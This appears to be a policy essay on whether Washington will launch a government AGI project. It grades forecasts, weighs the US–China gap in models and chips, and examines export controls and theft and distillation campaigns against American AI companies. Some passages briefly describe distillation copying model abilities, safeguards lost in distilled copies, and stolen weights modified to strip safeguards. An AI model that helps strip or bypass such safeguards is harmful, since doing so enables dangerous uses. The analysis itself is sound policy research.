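| Washington turns sombre and asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026/27 | Partly met | The intelligence chief leads AI policy, but Trump wants companies to police themselves |
| AI workers start to automate software engineering widely, with models trained on a $100 billion cluster | 2027/28 | Not yet due | Programmers already hand long tasks to AI agents |
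| Leading companies merge in a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due | Six companies signed the accord but remain competitors |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due | Agencies are building secure computing for their own use |
| The project builds a trillion-dollar cluster | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due | Stargate plans half that sum, for one company |

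Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology have been more accurate than his forecasts about government. Of the two forecasts judged correct, the one about revenue was judged more leniently, because it was checked against Nvidia's sales, which are largely other companies' spending on AI. Those sales show that investors believe in the technology, but not that its users pay $100 billion a year for it.

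The agents' attacks in the summer of 2026 were an early test of his theory that a frightening event would push Washington towards a government-led AGI project. Officials responded with a voluntary accord, a task force and a reporting system. This is only weak evidence against his theory, because nobody died and the companies stopped the agents. Officials might react very differently to an AI system that shut down a city's hospitals.

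He can also reply that he always expected the government to act late, which makes his forecast hard to test before the end of 2028. But he also thought a project would need a couple of years of preparation, so a project ready in 2028 should have started preparing by now. If it starts as suddenly as he expects, it will probably be unprepared.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes the government taking control more gradually. They present it as a planning tool rather than a literal forecast, and have since moved their timelines later and then earlier again. JD Vance has reportedly read it. The scenario's leading American company, OpenBrain, is fictional.

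| Date in *AI 2027* | What the US government does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon contracts directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | Largely met, with eight companies instead of one |
| February 2027 | After China steals a model, the president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team but does not nationalise it | Not yet due |
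| May 2027 | The Pentagon requires security clearances for people who work on OpenBrain's models | Not yet due |
| October 2027 | A committee of officials and company managers takes charge of oversight | Not yet due |

So far, events fit this gradual path better than Aschenbrenner's sudden one. But the only step whose predicted date has passed is the easiest, since the Pentagon already buys almost every kind of software. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president later uses the Defense Production Act to transfer rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The May 2026 agreements include no such transfer, and the Pentagon could keep buying from eight companies for decades without one.

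### Congress and the Commission

Most of the American programme depends on the president. A successor could cancel the Genesis order or close the Super Intelligence Force as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027, shortly before the Force and the Pentagon's steering committee are due to report. It could give the accord legal force, require companies to report incidents or fund a much larger Genesis Mission. Both houses would have to fund a national project on Aschenbrenner's scale, so a majority in either could block it. Overriding a Trump veto of rules on AI companies would take two-thirds of both houses, which neither party has. But a majority in one house can hold hearings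 and demand documents, so the midterms may affect what the public learns about the government's dealings with AI companies more than whether a project goes ahead.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation in 2024. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. ST&R's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes how the body would bring together the offices that handle export controls and sanctions. The Commission also asked for a large national programme in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), so it still wanted state-led technology programmes.

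The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) highlights China's effort to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to model weights, but does not highlight an American AGI project. 聯合新聞網 reports that its 30 recommendations include protecting sensitive data, strengthening semiconductor production and helping Taiwan resist Chinese pressure. A proposal for an AGI project could still appear further down the list, but the Commission would probably have given it more prominence if it wanted Congress to treat AGI as this generation's atomic bomb.

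Two days after the Commission's report, House committee chairmen published an investigation of Chinese AI models. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American businesses use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers want. A secret national project would be badly suited to supplying one, because part of its purpose would be to keep its weights from everyone else.

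### Other governments

Governments outside the United States and China have mostly paid for computing power and for models in their own languages. The table lists the plans they announced, or their national press reported, in 2024 and 2025.

| Government | Programme | Planned scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI gigafactories | €20 billion for up to five sites | Large computing centres where European companies and researchers can train models |
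| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Support for British AI companies and research |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models; a computing campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts of power for the campus | Open-weight models from a state institute; computing for American and local companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned company | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years | Data centres, Arabic models and AI services |
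| Japan | Support for a domestic foundation model | About ¥1 trillion over five years | AI for Japanese industry and robots |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | Cheap computing for start-ups and models in Indian languages |

None of these is a plan for the state to direct AGI development. The usual aim is to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, though the EU or Japan would also welcome a more capable model. A hospital in India, for example, may need a model that handles Tamil well and that a foreign government can't switch off. A model can meet both needs while being years behind the frontier.

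The sums are also small by frontier standards. The EU's €20 billion is less than a twentieth of what Stargate's partners said they would spend. The Gulf states have more money for AI and electricity, but they rely on American chips, whose export the US government controls.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates already own AI developers, so they have gone further towards state ownership than the United States. Ownership alone has not put them at the frontier, because the researchers, the chips and most of the experience of training the largest models are elsewhere.

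Britain is a harder case for Aschenbrenner's proposed coalition of democracies, to which it would contribute Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain could restrict DeepMind's activities in Britain or help guard its offices, but it could not hand the company over to a joint project without Google's agreement or an extraordinary use of state power. The US government would probably have at least as much say as Britain.

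### How far the United States has gone

The United States has reached procurement on the range from research funding to nationalisation. Its agencies buy frontier models from several companies and run them on government networks. It has also started voluntary audits, in which companies choose their own auditors and report to their own boards. Its best-known equity stake is further along the range, but the stake is in Intel, a chipmaker, and does not let officials decide what an AI developer trains.

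By Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government project, the classified networks come closest to giving the government its own copy of a model, though the Pentagon can use it only as each contract allows. The government has made almost no progress towards controlling when development starts and stops.

If in February the Force recommends a legal duty to report incidents, and Congress agrees, the United States would move into regulation. A directed contract would be a much bigger change. The government would have to commission a frontier model to its own specification, or tell a company to stop training one and expect it to comply.

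## How close China is

Fear of China is the most likely reason the US government would go from buying frontier models to directing how companies build them. That fear justifies a race only if Chinese developers are close to the American frontier and China is trying to build AGI. Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, although the companies that train them have far less computing power. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI is much weaker.

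### The gap between models

The smallest estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The estimate uses ratings from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

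The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no votes had changed. The 39-point gap is more informative because, by the usual chess rating formula, it implies that visitors would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

That is a slim lead, but Arena is a poor test of the abilities that would matter in a war. A model that is better at finding flaws in software has no advantage when a visitor asks for a birthday poem. Companies can also tune their models to score well on the site. And the gap that Stanford HAI describes as "effectively closed" was wider than in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1.

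Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in time instead. It estimates that open-weight models take about four months to match the best models of any kind. This is only a rough guide to China, since American companies also publish weights and some Chinese companies don't. Dola-Seed, a Chinese model whose weights aren't public, was ten points ahead of the best open-weight model on Arena.

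The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, finds a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. A model either breaks into the test network or fails to, so an appealing writing style can't improve its result.

In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner in the investigation, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But five months is only slightly less than six and falls within the usual range of estimates, so the case mostly supports those estimates. A model five months behind the frontier can now be more dangerous than before,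 especially once its weights are public.

All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test. If American companies hold back their best systems, the true gap is larger than it looks. Chinese developers have also made some of their progress through distillation, which can keep a company close behind a rival without helping it overtake that rival.

Whether a four-month gap is small depends on how fast AI improves. The gap hardly matters to a bank choosing a chatbot, but if AI takes over the research and progress speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

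### Money and chips

American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, while Chinese companies attracted $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The comparison understates China's spending because much of the money there comes from the state. Virtual Uncle, a blog, cites the AI Index's estimate that Chinese government funds have put $184 billion into AI companies since 2000. Even if all of that had been spent in 2025, China's total would have been about a third below the American one.

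Chinese developers have often lacked chips more than money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not funding.

David Feith, who favours tight export controls, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Huawei is even further behind in quantity. Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while American companies would make 6.89 million.

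Two bottlenecks, manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, explain much of this. At SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, only about 26% of advanced chips work, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, according to estimates collected by the investor Shayne Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. SMIC therefore has to start about three and a half times as many chips to get the same number of working ones. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a modern version, but only on a small scale.

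Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together and using more electricity, which China has plenty of. China generated twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Heffernan writes that it added more than eight times as much new generating capacity in 2025. He thinks energy will decide the contest, but for now China is short of chips. He estimates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use no more than a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

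The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar view in its 2026 report. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission found that Huawei remains behind Nvidia and that China has not solved its problems with processors, memory, chipmaking equipment or software. The Commission attributes the gap in computing power mainly to American export controls. It also found that Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in third countries, including Malaysia.

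China makes few advanced chips, yet its models are only months behind America's, partly because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Huawei's output is perhaps 2% of America's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which counts all the chips Chinese companies can use, projects that the United States will have about six or seven times as much computing power as China in 2027 if policy stays loose. Catching up is also easier than leading, because the follower already knows that the next step is possible and often roughly how to take it.

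### The rule against renting chips abroad

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that such sales would be refused with case-by-case review. In November the bureau tightened the rules on renting chips.

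The new rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone shipping advanced American chips to one needs a licence if they know the centre will give companies from China, or from certain other countries such as Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Without the licence, a data centre in Malaysia could rent 700 H100s to Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, but not 1,000. Sites that share workloads count as one, so two linked centres could not rent Moonshot 500 each without a licence either.

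Training a frontier model takes far more than 750 processors; xAI's clusters near Memphis have hundreds of thousands. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. It requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

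Enforcement will be difficult. A Chinese customer can rent computing power through an intermediary, and exporters depend on the data centre to find out who owns its customers. The Commerce Department has also been slow to act. According to Rhodium Group, it stalled for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

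The rule may not survive in court either. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, and that it had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. A company that challenged the rule would presumably cite the earlier advice.

Early signs suggest the rule could lengthen the lag. Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and that a source told Reuters the restrictions could delay it into 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. People close to these companies may have reasons to exaggerate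 the harm. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

Rhodium Group estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would change under two policies. In the first, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its export controls and stops licensing H200 sales to China.

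| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls give the United States a larger lead in every column. But the ratio in 2030 is the same under strict controls if China quickly learns to make chips as it is under lax controls if China doesn't. Opponents of controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to learn faster. That may be true, but Beijing is already pushing for this itself, and has told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites.

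### What China is trying to build

Chinese companies are open about wanting AGI. Liang has called it DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's first priority. Such statements also help attract staff and raise share prices, and neither man speaks for the government.

The Special Competitive Studies Project argues that the state has the same ambition. Its January 2025 memo names two national programmes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The Academy focuses on basic research and training researchers, while the Institute draws on neuroscience and the study of human thought. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at Georgetown University, think that state-backed Chinese researchers are pursuing AGI by several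 routes, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. If they are right, tests of chatbots could miss the most important work.

An institute with AGI in its name is much less than a crash programme to build AGI. Neither of the two institutes is among the Chinese developers that Stanford HAI lists near the top of the Arena leaderboard, and a government rushing to build AGI would more likely give its scarce chips to Alibaba or DeepSeek.

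China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan issued by its cabinet, the State Council, in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. The plan sets a target of more than 90% uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2030, but no date for reaching AGI.

*Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 called for a race to AGI, attributes China's advantage to its factories. A manufacturer might use a cheap open-weight model to inspect welds, record the model's mistakes and train a better inspector on them. The factory needs few advanced chips to do this, so export controls barely affect it. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which gives it many places to collect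 such data.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of policy and partly because of constraints on the industry. The constraints make their intentions hard to infer, because a company that cannot get 100,000 advanced chips will work on cheap, efficient models whether or not it would rather build superintelligence.

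The state supports this industry heavily. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that leading developers run at a loss with help from government funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. According to American Affairs, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees chip policy and has backed Huawei's leading role in it. The House Select Committee concluded in a separate investigation that Beijing wants control of every layer of AI technology, ANI reports in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). Beijing might want that control for an AGI project, or only because it expects more sanctions.

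Evidence of military interest is stronger. China's army wants AI in its command systems, targeting, logistics and weapons, a programme it calls "intelligentised" warfare. The Commission's 2026 report says the army is seeking Nvidia chips for this because Chinese ones are inferior, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). This is a good reason to restrict the chips, but it is little evidence about AGI. A missile can find a ship using a narrow model, and the Pentagon buys AI for many of the same purposes.

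No public evidence shows a central Chinese AGI project that would meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test. David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) describes brutal competition among Chinese developers. They also give away many of their best models, which the State Council encourages because it wants Chinese open-source AI to have international influence. A government that expected the next model to decide a war probably wouldn't let companies publish the model's weights.

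The wide-use reading therefore fits the public record better, but it could go out of date quickly. China already has the companies, the engineers and a party that can direct them, so its leaders could set up an AGI project in months if they became convinced that AGI was near. The United States is in much the same position, though its government has less power to direct companies and engineers.

### The German bomb

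The Manhattan Project's scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. After invading Norway in 1940, it also controlled the world's main source of heavy water, which is useful in some nuclear reactors. Many scientists on the American side were refugees who had worked with German physicists and respected them. They assumed that their former colleagues had also realized a bomb might be possible and had started work on it earlier.

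The physicist Samuel Goudsmit later recalled that by the end of 1942 some scientists in Chicago feared a German attack with radioactive material at Christmas, and that a few sent their families to the country. But Germany had already chosen not to build a bomb. In June 1942, when the Manhattan Project began, Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Germans continued a modest reactor project. It also needed heavy water, so Germany's interest in heavy water had misled the Allies.

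Goudsmit led the scientific side of Alsos, the mission that followed Allied armies across Europe looking for the German atomic bomb project. In Strasbourg in November 1944 he found papers showing that the project had barely got past basic research. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos soon afterwards because the reason for his work had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed.

The Allies had a roughly correct picture of what Germany had but misjudged what its government had decided to do with it. Much of the evidence about China also concerns what it has. Analysts can estimate Huawei's output and test a Chinese model on the day of its release, but the results would look much the same whether Beijing wanted AGI or better factories. To learn which it wants, they would need evidence of government decisions, such as budgets, orders to companies, and who gets the chips.

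A government can also underestimate a rival. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have one in mid-1953. So the German case is a reason to check what China is doing before starting a race, and to keep checking afterwards, but it is not a reason to assume that China isn't trying.

It also matters who estimates China's progress. General Groves ran the American atomic bomb project and also controlled the intelligence on Germany's. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that an American AGI project have its own division to track rivals' progress and prepare for crises. The project would need that information, but the division's analysts would have a conflict of interest, because they might have to report that the project no longer had a reason to hurry. A separate team in the intelligence agencies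 should make its own estimate and give it to Congress as well as the president.

### What would change the picture

The clearest sign of a close race would be a Chinese model that was not trained on American models' answers but matched the best American model within weeks on tests no developer had seen. Another sign would be a lag that stayed at four months through 2027 despite the November rule, since that would mean either that Chinese companies could keep up using Huawei's chips or that many restricted chips were getting past the controls. If Chinese developers had AI systems doing much of their research, the current lag would be a poor guide to the future.

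Several signs would suggest that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. It might take chips away from competing companies and pool them for one training run. It might stop companies from publishing the weights of their best models, and it has reportedly already considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Leading researchers might also stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

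None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A company might keep its weights private just to make money, and a delayed model could mean that the state had taken the company's chips or that the company had lost access to chips it rented in Malaysia. But if China's lag grew to more than a year while Beijing kept funding factory robots and letting companies publish the weights of their best models, it would be hard to say that China was racing the United States to AGI.

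## What spies and rivals have taken from AI companies

Thieves have taken trade secrets from American AI companies, and Chinese developers have copied some of their models' abilities by querying the models millions of times. This method, called distillation, is the form of copying with the most public evidence. Guards and locked buildings can't prevent it, because it works through the service the companies sell. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights, the theft that advocates of a national project fear most.

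### What a thief can gain

A model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explains why in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). A thief who gets the weights has the finished model without needing a world-class team, months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. The thief can also modify the model, for instance to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with a cyberattack. Running it still takes a lot of chips, so a stolen model is worth less to a country that is short of them.

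Algorithmic secrets are much easier to carry because, as Toner notes, one may fit in a single sentence. For a Chinese company that can't buy more chips, a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model is as good as having twice as many chips.

Distillation gives a rival less than either. Toner says a rival cannot use it to steal a whole model, but can use it to produce training data and so speed up or skip parts of its own development work. Chip designs are of limited use without a way to get the chips made, and TSMC runs most of the factories that could make them. A data-centre design might help China more at present, because Huawei relies on linking large numbers of weaker chips.

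The durations in this table are rough judgements.

| What the thief takes | What a rival gains | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, if the rival has the chips to run it | Months as a product; longer if the model can help build its successor |
| Algorithmic secrets | More capability from the same chips | Until others discover or publish the method, perhaps years |
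| A model's answers | Training data for the rival's own model | Months, until a better model appears and the copying has to start again |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Years of engineering work, if factories can use it | One or two generations of chips |

### Known thefts

A US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026. Toner says he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, a law against stealing trade secrets. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, he took large volumes of confidential files, many of them about the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. Prosecutors did not charge him until 2024. By the time of the verdict, Google and anyone he might have given the designs to had had more than two years to move on to newer ones.

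In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported this only in July 2024. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives had not told the public and believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The case is good evidence that OpenAI was vulnerable at the time, though not of Chinese espionage. If one person could read its researchers' discussions, a large intelligence agency could presumably have read them too.

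A company can also lose secrets through its suppliers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could be used to train advanced models. A national project would have the same problem with any supplier it left outside its security perimeter.

Weights have leaked as well, though the known cases did not involve spies. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older, unreleased model. It was not a frontier model, and people learned of the leak because the copy appeared online. A government that stole weights to gain an advantage over its rivals would be unlikely to publish them.

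### The distillation campaigns

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports.

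The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it found that three Chinese companies had gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resellers helped them, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
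| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Some of the companies wanted more from Claude than answers to copy. A developer can improve a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the better attempts. DeepSeek used Claude to judge which attempts were better. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, so its own model could learn the steps as well as the result.

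Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that the older model's answers had quickly lost their value.

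DeepSeek, the company discussed most in Washington, made about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Anthropic could count only the use of its own models, so DeepSeek could have used other companies' models more heavily.

In April the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the next day Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). Asia Times reports that Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but Kratsios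 gave no details of how the government had reached its conclusion about K3, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 before it could query Fable. Fable's answers could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's training, though those weeks can matter a great deal to how well a model reasons or writes code.

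In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) to the three companies Anthropic had named. The three US agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

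Some of the agencies' dates conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out at the start of that year. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the mismatch. The list of models that Moonshot used also includes one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems cast doubt on the details more than on the overall finding, which agrees with what the companies had reported separately.

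China has rejected the American claims and accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism", according to Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs*. Others object that distillation is common, and Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, notes that Elon Musk told a federal court it was "standard practice" among AI companies. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks the suspicion of Chinese users with grey-market accounts is probably overblown, because many are students and professors who want to try the best models. This is a good reason not to count every such account as an attack, but it is less persuasive when thousands of accounts send variations of the same request all day.

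The companies' legal case against distillation is weaker than the word "theft" implies. Distillation is a breach of contract because it violates their terms of service, and the Trump administration defends ordinary distillation as part of open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration objects to large-scale, covert copying. A House bill would have the government identify the offenders and consider sanctioning them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

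### How much China owes to distillation

The three agencies call the copying the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner, who testified five months earlier, thought the public evidence did not show how much copying mattered, and that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason China keeps up. She credited Chinese researchers with real innovation and warned against policies that assume otherwise.

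Both views are possible. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic found produced 1,000 words, Claude's answers would total 16 billion words. Developers train frontier models on several trillion words, so those answers would be less than 1% of the training data. But most of the rest is ordinary internet text, and a few billion words of careful reasoning and working code, used at the end of training, could improve a model far more than their share implies.

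Anthropic also has an interest in how much of China's AI progress is attributed to copying. It supports export controls on chips, and China's rapid progress is one of the main arguments that the controls have failed. That argument is weaker if the progress depends on copying, as Anthropic says much of it does. Anthropic's count of accounts is still useful evidence, but it doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without those accounts.

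Two House committees have sided with the agencies. In April 2025 the House Select Committee had already found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful techniques to copy American models, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. In their joint report of 20 November 2026, the select committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

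The November report's finding relies on much of the same evidence as the September advisory, so the two are not separate confirmations. The committees' own investigation concentrated on how three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, came to use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the report drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The report cites federal investigations for its claims about proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Its classified annex may contain more evidence.

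The committees also found that American data-labelling companies, which prepare and grade training examples, were supplying Chinese developers, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop these sales. American companies also gain capabilities from Chinese developers. Anysphere, for example, built its main model on one of Moonshot's.

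Copied abilities also spread beyond commercial chatbots. Sunny Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, reviewed more than 60 papers in which Chinese military scientists reportedly tried to transfer the reasoning of Western models into smaller systems they could run themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says people already use such systems, or propose to, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI says a model's safeguards often disappear in the copying, so the copy may help with dangerous biology or chemistry when the original would have refused.

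### Gladstone AI's claim

The strongest public claim about espionage comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who say China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They think other countries probably have too.

Harris and Harris draw part of their evidence from interviews with people inside the companies, conducted for an earlier investigation between 2022 and early 2024. Insiders claimed that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some companies shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former official of the Pentagon's innovation unit said that legislators would want to shut everything down if they knew how compromised one company might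 be.

The Ding case is one of several that are public. In another, Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that gave them access to sensitive data on its cloud servers. A Chinese hacking group also sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, though OpenAI said in October 2024 that the attempt had failed.

The Microsoft case is worrying because Microsoft has far more experience defending itself against states than a young AI company does. It shows what Chinese hackers can do, but it isn't evidence that they have hacked Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The insiders' claims would be such evidence if anyone could check them, but Harris and Harris do not publicly name the companies, models or states involved. The researcher's joke about spies shows that he distrusted his employer's security, but not that he knew of a theft.

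"Penetrated" could also cover anything from a company with one junior employee who passes gossip to Chinese intelligence to one whose weights Beijing copies every month. A single informant is easy to believe at a large company that hires internationally and that a determined state wants to watch. Monthly theft of the weights would undermine the idea of an American lead, and that claim needs much better evidence. Harris and Harris also say that most of the companies had improved their security somewhat by April 2025, so the insiders' stories may be out of date.

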